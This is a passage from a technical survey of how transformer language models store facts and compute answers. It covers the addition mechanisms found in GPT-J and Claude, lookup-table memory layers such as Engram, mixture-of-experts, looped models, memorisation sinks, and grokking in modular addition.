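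Problems the model got wrong matched more of these units on average than problems it got right, so its mistakes don't come from a shortage of rules. On the problems it got wrong, though, the units gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released checkpoints from training, the rules were already the main mechanism at the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, and they developed gradually from there. Since the researchers defined the types of rule themselves, they could have missed a more orderly structure that connects the rules.

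### Rotation on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, claim to have found such a structure. They model the activations for a number $a$ as a fixed matrix times the list

$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers. The first entry, $a$ itself, stretches the circle into a helix.

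Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the dial for $T = 10$, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position for numbers ending in 5. On the dial for $T = 100$, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95.

To test whether models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then put in the right number's activations or an approximation of them. The helix approximation, which describes a number with nine values, raised the correct answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the full activations and 6.1 for nine values from a standard compression method. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations entirely.

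In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers being added to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that turns the two helices into one. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Models that split numbers into single digits must need another method to combine the digits.

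### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

The third account comes from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a looked-up last digit. This fits quite well with the other two accounts, because the narrow rules use the same kinds of information, and the rough size and last digit resemble the slow and fast dials of the helix. The resemblance to the helix is only suggestive, because the Haiku study identified individual features rather than a helix.

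The link between the narrow rules and the helix is stronger, because both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of single units in GPT-J rises and falls with the two numbers and their sum, most often in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A unit that follows the sum in a cycle of 10 implements a rule about the last digit, while a unit with a cycle of 100 responds to a broad range of results. The two groups probably describe many of the same units, the first group by what each unit responds to and Kantamneni and Tegmark by the pattern the units form together.

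They do disagree about how organised the process is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules, many of which promote answers directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe two stages, where the model first represents the sum and then reads the answer from that representation. The evidence from GPT-J supports the two stages, but the missing step leaves it unclear whether the model really rotates anything. It could use the identity

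$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$

or it could store a result for each pair of last digits, as Haiku's lookup features do, and produce the helix for that result. A hundred entries would cover every pair.

Targeted damage could help show whether a model adds using a small table of last digits or a general rotation. Removing one table entry should affect only sums with that entry's pair of last digits, whereas damaging the rotation should affect sums throughout the range.

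In all three accounts, the model calculates sums from small stored parts. Those parts would be used for little besides arithmetic, so any of the accounts could explain why the model got the total number of sheep wrong after the curvature edit. This process is also less reliable than a computer's addition instruction. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B was right 98.0% of the time.

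### Specialised layers and a single direction

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for a broader division between recall and reasoning in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning tasks, some of them puzzles about unfamiliar languages. Disabling the parts they had linked to recall lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling the parts linked to reasoning lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%.

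Separable functions would produce this pattern, but with 30 questions of each kind, the main effects amount to only four or five questions. The tasks also differ in ways that have little to do with reasoning. In one reasoning question, the prompt includes the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and the model has to name the continent Paris is in. An attention head that reads facts from the prompt would be more active on this question than on "What is the capital of France?"

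Fartale and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers mainly support recall and deeper layers support reasoning. Their list of consistently specialised layers doesn't fit this well, because it includes layers 1, 2 and 18 as reasoning layers and recall layers spread from 3 to 25.

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) proposes a simpler division, in which a single direction in a model's activations separates questions that need reasoning from questions that need memory. A training method called DiRL uses such a direction as a fixed guide during reinforcement learning. This assumes that the direction still separates the two kinds of question as the weights change.

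In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested that assumption on Qwen3-0.6B with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly, which matched the accuracy of a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions. But a classifier based only on which words a question contained reached 96%, so the direction may largely reflect the difference in vocabulary between the two sets.

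Nabi then compared this model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. A newly fitted probe still classified 99.5% of the questions correctly, but the direction had changed, with an average cosine of 0.45 between old and new, an angle of about 63 degrees. Part of that difference may come from uncertainty in finding the direction, since two methods applied to the same model gave directions with an average cosine of only 0.85. But 0.45 is far above the value of about 0.03 expected for random directions in the same number of dimensions, so the new direction still partly matches the old one.

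DiRL might still work with a fixed direction, because a direction can usefully guide training even if its meaning drifts. The study covers one small model and one retrained version of it. Nabi also didn't change any activations along the direction, so the results can't show whether the direction controls how the model answers.

### Wrong answers that depend on the right ones

It is hard to divide a model into separate parts for recall and reasoning when recall depends on reasoning. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) produced such cases by training small transformers from scratch on tasks with some wrong answers. In one task, the model added four-digit numbers, and 5% of the training sums had a random result, which the model could learn only by memorising it. For example, the data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

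The model learned to add before it memorised the errors. By step 4,000 it predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to give the wrong answers it was trained on only after step 5,000.

Even after memorising wrong answers, the model kept working out the right ones. For the memorised errors, Du and colleagues could read the correct first digit from the activations just before the last layer in about 50% of cases, and the wrong one in about 10%. After the last layer, they could read the correct digit in about 0% of cases and the wrong one in about 100%.

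A second task asked about invented people, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" As with the Dallas question, a model that reasons must first find an intermediate result, here Adam's mentor. When the researchers erased the information about the mentor from the activations, the model also became substantially worse at giving wrong answers it had memorised, even though it could have recalled these without finding the mentor first. The effect was smaller than on new questions that it had to work out. Memorised answers appear to depend on several parts of the question as well as the intermediate result, so the model can still sometimes recall them when one of these is missing.

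The addition model memorised errors as small exceptions to its existing rules. One unit was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. As the model memorised this error, the unit's activity on that example fell from 2.07 to 0.18, but its overall pattern of activity stayed largely the same.

The researchers could undo the exceptions by replacing the activations of an upper feed-forward layer with those from before memorisation. The model then stopped giving most of the wrong answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose to 100%. Similarly, the image classifier gave many of the true labels once the edit had removed the memorised ones. In these small models, a researcher can remove the memorised errors and keep the addition, but damage to the reasoning also damages the memories that build on it. A memorised phone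 number may not depend on reasoning in this way, because it isn't an exception to a rule.

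## Designs that separate storage from computation

In a trained transformer, the weights that hold the facts also process the input. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), C. R. Gallistel and Adam Philip King argued that a computing system needs something else, a memory that it can write and read apart from its processing. They were writing about brains, and their argument has four main premises:

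1. Animals compute with values they acquired at different times. A desert ant that has wandered in search of food can walk straight home, so it must have added each new step to the sum of the earlier ones.
2. An operation like addition needs both of its inputs at once. Something therefore has to carry the earlier value forward in a form that the operation can use.
3. There are too many possible inputs for a table of ready-made answers. An ant that takes 20 steps, each in one of eight directions, can follow about $10^{18}$ different paths.
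4. The same operation has to work on any value, so the system needs a way to find a value that doesn't depend on what the value is. An address does this.

Gallistel and King concluded that brains must contain an addressable memory. They doubted that changes in the connections between neurons could provide it, because many experiences alter the same connection and nothing can then read out what each experience contributed.

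Researchers who work on distributed networks reply that a network does not need such a memory. The ant needs to keep only two numbers, its distance east and its distance north of the nest, and a recurrent network can hold these in activity that feeds back into itself. A network can also store many pairs in one matrix and retrieve them by similarity, as a linear associative memory does.

Transformers provide some evidence for and against separating storage from computation. The attention cache is a memory that the model writes and reads while it runs, although queries find entries by similarity rather than by address. Facts learned in training are stored in the same weights that do the processing, yet models recall a great many of them. The case for separate storage is therefore stronger for new values that arise at run time than for facts learned in training. Researchers can test whether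 a network would benefit from a separate store for its facts by comparing networks that have the same size and use the same amount of computation but devote different shares of their weights to storage.

### Larger stores at the same running cost

An ordinary feed-forward layer uses all its weights on every token, so doubling its size doubles its work. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token:

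$$y = \sum_{e \,\in\, \mathrm{Top}(h)} g_e(h)\,E_e(h)$$

Here $E_e$ is an expert, $g_e(h)$ is the weight that the router gives it, and $\mathrm{Top}(h)$ is the set of experts with the highest weights. Adding experts enlarges the model but leaves the computation per token almost unchanged.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens. Both use 3.8 billion weights per token, but one has 4.1 billion weights in total and no experts, while the other has 26.7 billion, mostly in experts. Adding experts raised the score on TriviaQA from 33.0% to 48.8% and on the word problems of GSM8K from 35.5% to 58.4%. Recall and reasoning both improved, so this design lets a model grow without using more weights per token, but it doesn't separate storage from computation. Nor do the experts divide knowledge neatly by subject.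 Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, cite evidence that experts tend to specialise in features of grammar instead of meaning, and that their contents often overlap.

A learned memory layer is closer to pure storage. It has a very large table of keys and values, and reads only the values whose keys best match the current query. Comparing the query with every key would be slow, so Guillaume Lample and colleagues proposed in 2019 to build each key from two halves. With 1,000 first halves and 1,000 second halves, a layer has a million keys but can find the best ones with little more than 2,000 comparisons. In work published in 2025, Vincent-Pierre Berges and colleagues at Meta enlarged such tables to 128 billion weights and found the largest gains on factual questions.

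Retrieval moves the store outside the network. A search program finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt, where the model reads them through attention. The collection of documents can grow without changing the weights, and correcting a document can correct the answer if the search finds it and the model follows it. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues introduced PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and found that retrieval helped most with the obscure ones. On popular subjects, models often did as well from memory, and a misleading passage could make their answers worse.

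The search also needs the right query. A search for "the capital of the state containing Dallas" may find no passage with the answer. The model then has to combine facts from two searches, first for the state and then for its capital.

### A table of word sequences

Some of what a model recalls depends only on a few neighbouring words, yet an ordinary transformer computes it over several layers. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work in which a model processes the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". The vector at "Wales" represents a country after the first three layers, a royal title after layers 4 and 5, and Diana only in layer 6.

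Engram, the design that Cheng and colleagues introduced in January 2026, looks such phrases up in a table:

1. It treats variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same token, which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%.
2. At each position, it takes the last two tokens as one sequence and the last three as another.
3. Eight hash functions turn each sequence into eight row numbers, each for a different part of the table.
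4. The layer joins the 16 rows into one vector $e$, and a gate determines how much of it to add to the residual stream.

A hash function is a fixed formula that turns any input into a number within a certain range. Engram uses hashing because 99,000 tokens can form nearly 10 billion pairs and about $10^{15}$ triples, too many to give each its own row. As a result, unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. But two sequences that share one row will almost certainly differ in the other seven, so their joined vectors still differ.

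The gate checks whether the retrieved vector fits the context:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha\, W_V e$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $d$ is the number of entries in it, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Leaving out some learned scaling, "norm" gives each vector a length of $\sqrt d$, so the fraction equals $\sqrt d$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A slight match or mismatch is enough to open or close the gate. With $d$ = 2,560, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, and a cosine of -0.05 gives 0.07. A small convolution then mixes in the gated outputs from a few earlier positions.

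The row numbers depend only on the text, so a program can calculate them in advance and fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory while the graphics processor works on the first layers. When Cheng and colleagues stored a table of 100 billion weights this way, their two test models ran at most 2.8% slower. The network's activations affect the gate but not the address, which makes this table more like a computer's memory than any other part of a language model except the table that turns tokens into vectors.

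### Dividing a fixed number of weights

Cheng and colleagues then tested how many weights to move from experts to the table. They fixed the total number of weights, the number used per token and the amount of training, and varied only how the model divides its inactive weights between experts that the router doesn't select and table rows that the layer doesn't read. In a model with 9.9 billion weights, the loss was 1.7248 with only experts and 1.7109 with the best division. The model with the best division therefore gives the right token about 1.4% more probability on average.

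The best share for the table was 20–25%, both in this model and in one with 5.7 billion weights. With about 60% in the table, the models did roughly as well as with experts alone, and larger shares made them worse. A table can replace some computation, but the model still needs experts for anything that depends on more than the last few words.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained a second version of the 26.7-billion-weight model with experts, giving it 55 experts to choose from instead of 72. They used the freed weights for a table of 5.7 billion weights. Both versions use 3.8 billion weights per token and were trained on the same data.

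| Benchmark | What it tests | Experts only | Experts and table |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| HumanEval | writing short programs | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA | facts, many of them obscure | 19.2 | 19.4 |

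(The abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4 points, but the reported scores differ by 3.0.)

Surprisingly, the memory improved reasoning more than recall. This may be partly because both versions have the same number of weights. If a weight holds about 2 bits of factual knowledge wherever it is in the model, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest, moving weights into a table doesn't increase the total capacity. A larger version with 18.5 billion weights in the table does have more capacity, but its gains on facts were also modest, with scores of 51.8 on TriviaQA and 21.2 on PopQA. Cheng and colleagues suspect that it needed more training.

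### Why a table helps with reasoning

The researchers attribute the gain in reasoning to the early layers no longer having to rebuild fixed phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. To test this, they turned the vector after each layer into a prediction and compared it with the model's final prediction. With a table, the predictions approached the final one sooner, and the difference was largest in the early layers. They also compared the vectors that the model produces for names with and without a table. The vectors at layer 5 with a table were most similar to those at about layer 12 without one.

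The best position for the table fits this explanation. In a smaller, 12-layer model, a single table worked best at layer 2, where it lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.770. It helped less in deeper layers, and layer 1 was also worse, probably because attention had not yet supplied any context for the gate there.

Identifying a subject earlier could help with questions like the one about Dallas, since more layers would remain for the second lookup. But similar vectors are only indirect evidence, because they don't show what the model does with the remaining layers. The table also seems to free attention for other work. When Cheng and colleagues compared versions with equal loss, the one with a table scored 97.0% at finding several items in a long text, compared with 84.2% for the one without.

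### Switching the table off

To test what the table stores, Cheng and colleagues set its output to zero in the finished model. The model kept between 29% (TriviaQA) and 44% of its original scores on factual tests. On reading tests, where the passage contains the answer, it kept between 81% and 93% (the Chinese test C3). The difference suggests that the table is a separable memory, but the researchers caution that the model never ran without it during training, so removing it may cause errors unrelated to missing facts. They therefore interpret only the results at the two extremes, factual questions and reading.

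Their results support the caution. A model that keeps 29% of its TriviaQA score answers about 15% of the questions correctly, whereas the version trained without a table answered 48.8% correctly. The other weights can evidently store most of these facts, but training puts them in the table when there is one.

DeepSeek and Qwen have since released models with tables of this kind. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences repeated the test on both.

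| Model | Table's share of the model file | PopQA with and without the table | TriviaQA with and without the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40% | 52.4 → 15.6 | 82.8 → 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 28% | 39.6 → 26.7 | 75.4 → 65.7 |

Without its table, the DeepSeek model still gave well-formed answers, with the wrong facts. It kept 83% of its TriviaQA score but only 30% of its PopQA score, so in this model the table matters mostly for obscure facts. The gates show the same pattern. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate is 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When Chen and colleagues compressed the table to about 1 bit per number, the model named Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. Across PopQA, this compression lowered the score by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.5 points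 on the most popular.

These results confirm that the tables hold facts in models outside Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but they can't confirm the gain in reasoning because Chen and colleagues didn't train matching models without tables.

### A table that training switched off

Vollmer (2026), an independent developer, trained models with such a table from scratch and got a negative result. *Think Twice* describes Logos, a language model with 10.2 billion weights plus 1.8 billion in a table of word sequences. During training the gates closed almost completely, to average values between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Deleting the table from the finished model changed the loss by less than 0.001, and Vollmer released the model without it.

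Vollmer suggests two causes. The layers before the table already combine neighbouring tokens, which makes the lookup redundant, and hash collisions add noise. Collisions are probably not the whole explanation. In an experiment summarised by Chen and colleagues, Tao Lin gave frequent sequences their own rows in a small model, and the loss did not improve.

Differences from Engram may matter more. The gate in Logos compares the residual stream with a fixed learned vector instead of the retrieved vector, so it can't check whether a particular row fits the context. Cheng and colleagues found that context-aware gating, which makes this check, was one of the three components whose removal did the most damage. Each hash function in Logos also has only about 1.7 million rows, compared with 16 million in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The result therefore shows that a table can be useless in some designs, but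 it isn't a failed replication of Engram.

### Changing the entries

A row in Engram is the same whatever the surrounding passage is about, and the gate can only scale it. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) gives each token several entries and uses the current activations to choose among them, so "python" can have different entries for the programming language and the snake. In tests, a network with 135 million weights needed 0.8785 bits to encode each byte of new text without a table, 0.8636 with a plain table of two-token sequences, and 0.8610 with the best version of MoME at the same table size. The plain table provided most of the improvement.

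*EngramEdit* (2026) uses the table to update facts. It leaves the trained rows unchanged and stores a separate correction for each chosen word sequence, which the model adds whenever that exact sequence appears. Because the corrections don't go through the hash functions, an edit can't affect an unrelated sequence that shares a row. This makes the store more addressable than a weight matrix. But each address is a phrase rather than a fact, so a correction attached to "Space Needle" has no direct effect on a question about "Seattle's best-known tower".

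### More computation from the same weights

Looped models instead add computation without adding storage, by running the same layers several times for each token. A model that runs its 12 layers four times does as much computation as one with 48 layers, but has a quarter as many layer weights.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) used Allen-Zhu and Li's method to measure how looping affects stored knowledge. The researchers trained small models with 1 to 40 million weights, some running their layers once and others four times. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per weight, so the extra computation added no capacity. According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), the same study found that looping maintained or improved performance on questions that combine several facts.

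This fits the idea that ordinary models often find the first fact too late to look up the second, because a looped model runs its early layers again on the next round, as in back-patching. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites a related finding by Kohli and colleagues that the number of rounds needed for a correct answer rises in steps as the chain of facts gets longer. It also cites evidence from Fu and colleagues that a bridge entity can be readable after one round but not in the form the next round needs, so repeating the layers doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

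Looping also suits problems where every stage is the same, such as tracking swaps by combining them in rounds. A looped transformer can reuse one copy of the combining operation, while an ordinary transformer needs a separate copy for every round. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that looped transformers can solve such problems with nearly the smallest possible depth and far fewer weights, but it does not prove that training will find those weights.

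*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) varied both computation and storage. Looping improved results in mathematics but did little for commonsense questions, which depend more on knowledge of the world. Adding memory banks, which are extra trainable storage, narrowed the gap on commonsense questions. These results fit the idea that storage and computation are separate resources, but the researchers call them preliminary. They measured mathematics by how well the models predicted text, not by whether answers were correct, and they don't know whether the pattern holds in models with billions of weights.

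### Separating prediction from run-time memory

A transformer also combines two jobs in its activations. The vector at each position has to predict the next token and produce the keys and values that later positions will read. After "The capital of France is", the model has to predict "Paris" immediately, but predicting the text of a later paragraph may require other information from the same position.

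*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses separate positions for storage and prediction. The model inserts an extra "predict" token after every token of text and predicts the next token only from that extra position. It discards the keys and values of the predict tokens once they are more than 64 tokens old, but keeps those of the text tokens in the cache. Both kinds of position use the same weights.

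The extra positions nearly double the computation in training, so the researchers also trained two controls with extra positions. One does both jobs at the extra position, and the other keeps all the keys and values. The table gives the loss for the smallest and largest of five model sizes.

| Design | 53 million weights | 1.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.107 | 2.458 |
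| Extra positions, both jobs together | 3.086 | 2.410 |
| Extra positions, everything kept | 3.073 | 2.411 |
| Extra positions, separate jobs | 3.065 | 2.390 |

Separating storage from computation gave the lowest loss at every size. These models also scored 2.3 to 3.1 points higher than ordinary transformers on five standard tests.

Monea and colleagues conclude that the separation matters more than the extra computation, but the table only partly supports this. In the largest model, doing both jobs at the extra position lowered the loss by 0.048, and separating them lowered it by another 0.020. In the smallest model, each change lowered it by 0.021. The advantage over an ordinary transformer grows with model size because the extra computation helps more, while the benefit of separation stays about the same.

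Separating the two jobs matters more on text from other sources. On that text, the largest model's average loss fell from 3.487 to 3.433 when both jobs were done at the extra position, and to 3.338 when they were separated. The evidence comes mostly from single training runs, although the researchers repeated one small experiment three times and found the same order.

### Giving memorised text its own neurons

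Removing memorised text from a finished model tends to damage other abilities, as when the curvature edit also impaired arithmetic. Ghosal and colleagues found that the difficulty depends on the text. They trained a model on short children's stories, with 100 of them repeated 128 times each, and ran a second version in which the repeated texts ended in random tokens. Switching off the units most responsible for a repeated text removed the random endings fairly well, but it either failed to remove the ordinary stories or made the model worse at new ones. An ordinary story shares its grammar and vocabulary with the other stories, so the model can memorise it with units it also needs for general language.

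As a remedy, Ghosal and colleagues let repeated texts change only a set of memorisation units and let all other text change the rest. This failed for two reasons. First, most units learned nothing from the repeated texts, so they missed the useful general patterns in them. Second, the units came to depend on each other because they were all active together during training, so removing the memorisation units still damaged the model. Similar dependence could explain some of the performance lost when researchers switch off an Engram table.

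Their own method, memorisation sinks, divides each feed-forward layer into shared units (70%), which every text trains, and a pool (30%). Each text has an identifying number that determines which pool units are active, so a repeated text always activates the same ones. General patterns build up in the shared units because every text reinforces them. Details of one text fade from the shared units while the model trains on others, but they last longer in the pool, where fewer texts overwrite them. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool.

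In the small model, this raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about two-thirds of its level in a model that hadn't memorised them. The loss on new stories stayed close to that of a normally trained model. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the method closed at least half of the gap between repeated and new stories. The shared units therefore still contain some memorised text, and Ghosal and colleagues haven't tested whether a determined attacker could extract it.

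The method also depends on identifying repeated texts. It still worked when 10% of the repeats had the wrong number, but isolated the memorised text much less well at 50%. Numbering texts by topic or source might let a developer remove a whole subject in the same way, but Ghosal and colleagues leave this to future work.

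## From memorised examples to general rules

Ordinary training adjusts a network only until it gets its training examples right. A network with enough weights could do this by memorising the examples, and it would then fail on new ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that image classifiers have enough weights to memorise their training images but still do well on new ones.

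They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They trained the same networks once with the real labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. The runs below used no weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or any other explicit measure against memorising.

| Network | Real labels, training images | Real labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
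|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0% | 85.8% | 100.0% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 100.0% | 52.4% | 100.0% | 10.5% |

Random labels contain no pattern, so accuracy on new images falls to the 10% expected from guessing. Networks of this size can easily store the labels. The labels of 50,000 training images amount to about 166,000 bits, and the small Inception network has 1.65 million weights, so it needs to store only about 0.1 bits per weight.

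Classical learning theory guarantees that test error will be close to training error if the class of models is too limited to fit arbitrary labels. These networks can fit arbitrary labels, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that supposing training can reach only a small part of the class doesn't help, because the same training procedure also found the weights that fit random labels. Explicit penalties don't solve the puzzle either, since adding weight decay to the Inception run raised its accuracy on new images only from 85.8% to 86.0%.

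Many settings of the weights fit the real labels, but most of them would be useless on new images. Why training finds one that works on new images is still an open question, and it is easier to study on a task where researchers can state the rule exactly.

### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs, and each answer takes 6.8 bits to store, so a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits.

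Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. It has roughly 227,000 weights. Even at 0.78 bits per weight, the capacity measured for random labels, it could store the full table twice. It learned a rule instead, and Nanda and colleagues worked out what the rule is:

1. The embedding table turns each number $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the position at angle $wa$ on a circle. It does this for several frequencies $w = 2\pi k/113$.
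2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the positions of $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, using the identity for $\cos(x+y)$ that GPT-J might also use, and a similar one for $\sin(x+y)$.
3. The output matrices give every possible answer $c$ the score

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The right answer gets the highest score because all its angles are whole turns, where the cosine is 1.

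For example, take 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7. One step is 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. They add up to 462.9, which is one turn plus 102.9, the position of 2. These are the scores with frequencies $k$ = 1 and $k$ = 2:

| Answer | Score, $k$ = 1 | Score, $k$ = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | -0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | -0.22 | -0.90 | -1.12 |
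| 5 or 6 | -0.90 | 0.62 | -0.28 |

The extra frequency widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more with a modulus of 113, where a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network uses five frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If it weighted them equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59.

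Interventions support this account. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They could also read the combined angles from the feed-forward layer, whereas nobody has isolated the step that combines the angles in GPT-J's ordinary addition.

Other networks learn related methods. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), transformers learn modular multiplication by turning it into addition. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so adding the exponents gives their product, $3^6$, which is 1. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric features in a model that generates images of the answers. Networks do not always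 learn the circular method, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

### Grokking

Nanda and colleagues' network soon gave the right answer for all of its roughly 3,830 training pairs but did badly on pairs outside the training set. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI had discovered this kind of delayed generalisation and named it grokking.

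Knowing the rule let Nanda and colleagues follow its growth before it showed in the test results. They repeatedly kept only the five frequencies in the network's outputs, which shows how well the rule works by itself. They also removed only those five and checked the training pairs, which shows how much the network still relies on memory. Training had three phases:

1. **Memorising** (passes 0 to 1,400). The network learns the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
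2. **Building the rule** (1,400 to 9,400). Training and test loss hardly change, but the network relies more and more on the five frequencies to answer the training pairs.
3. **Removing the memorised solution** (9,400 to 14,000). The weights shrink sharply and test accuracy jumps.

The jump in accuracy therefore comes after the network has built most of the rule. Until the jump, the memorised solution still contributes to the outputs, and its contribution is wrong on new pairs.

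The delay depends on how much data the network gets. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training pairs, training and test loss fall together and grokking does not occur.

### Why the rule can replace the table

After the network answers every training pair correctly, training continues to lower the loss by making the right answers more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay works against this by adding $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\theta$ is the list of all weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A solution that produces the same confidence from smaller weights therefore has a lower total loss.

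In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that, with enough training examples, a general rule can match the confidence of memorisation with a smaller weight penalty. Each additional example increases the penalty for memorising, whereas the rule already covers it. Suppose a certain level of confidence incurs a penalty of 10 with the rule and 1 for every 200 examples with memorisation. With 4,000 examples, memorisation incurs a penalty of 20, so the rule has the lower penalty. With 1,000, memorisation incurs only 5, and the network should keep using it. The critical size is 2,000 examples, where the two penalties are equal. Grokking also requires the rule to be slower to learn, because otherwise the network would use it from the start.

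Varma and colleagues tested this on the same task. As the number of examples grew, networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

The theory also predicted that a network that has learned the rule would lose it if training continued on a small enough subset of the data, because memorising would again be more efficient than using the rule. Nobody had reported this effect before. It occurred even though the subset contained no new examples. Test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero below a critical subset size, which, as predicted, did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Near that size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with a mixture of rule and memory, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%.

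These results are strong evidence for networks trained with weight decay, but the evidence for networks trained without it is mixed. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar penalty, but other networks have. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a network of about 12,000 weights to add modulo 10, using ten runs for each strength of weight decay. The network grokked in 20% of runs with no decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0, where the penalty prevented learning. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that grokking doesn't require weight decay.

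The size of the weights may not be the right measure either. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The network still grokked, although the Euclidean norm of its weights, which weight decay reduces, went up.

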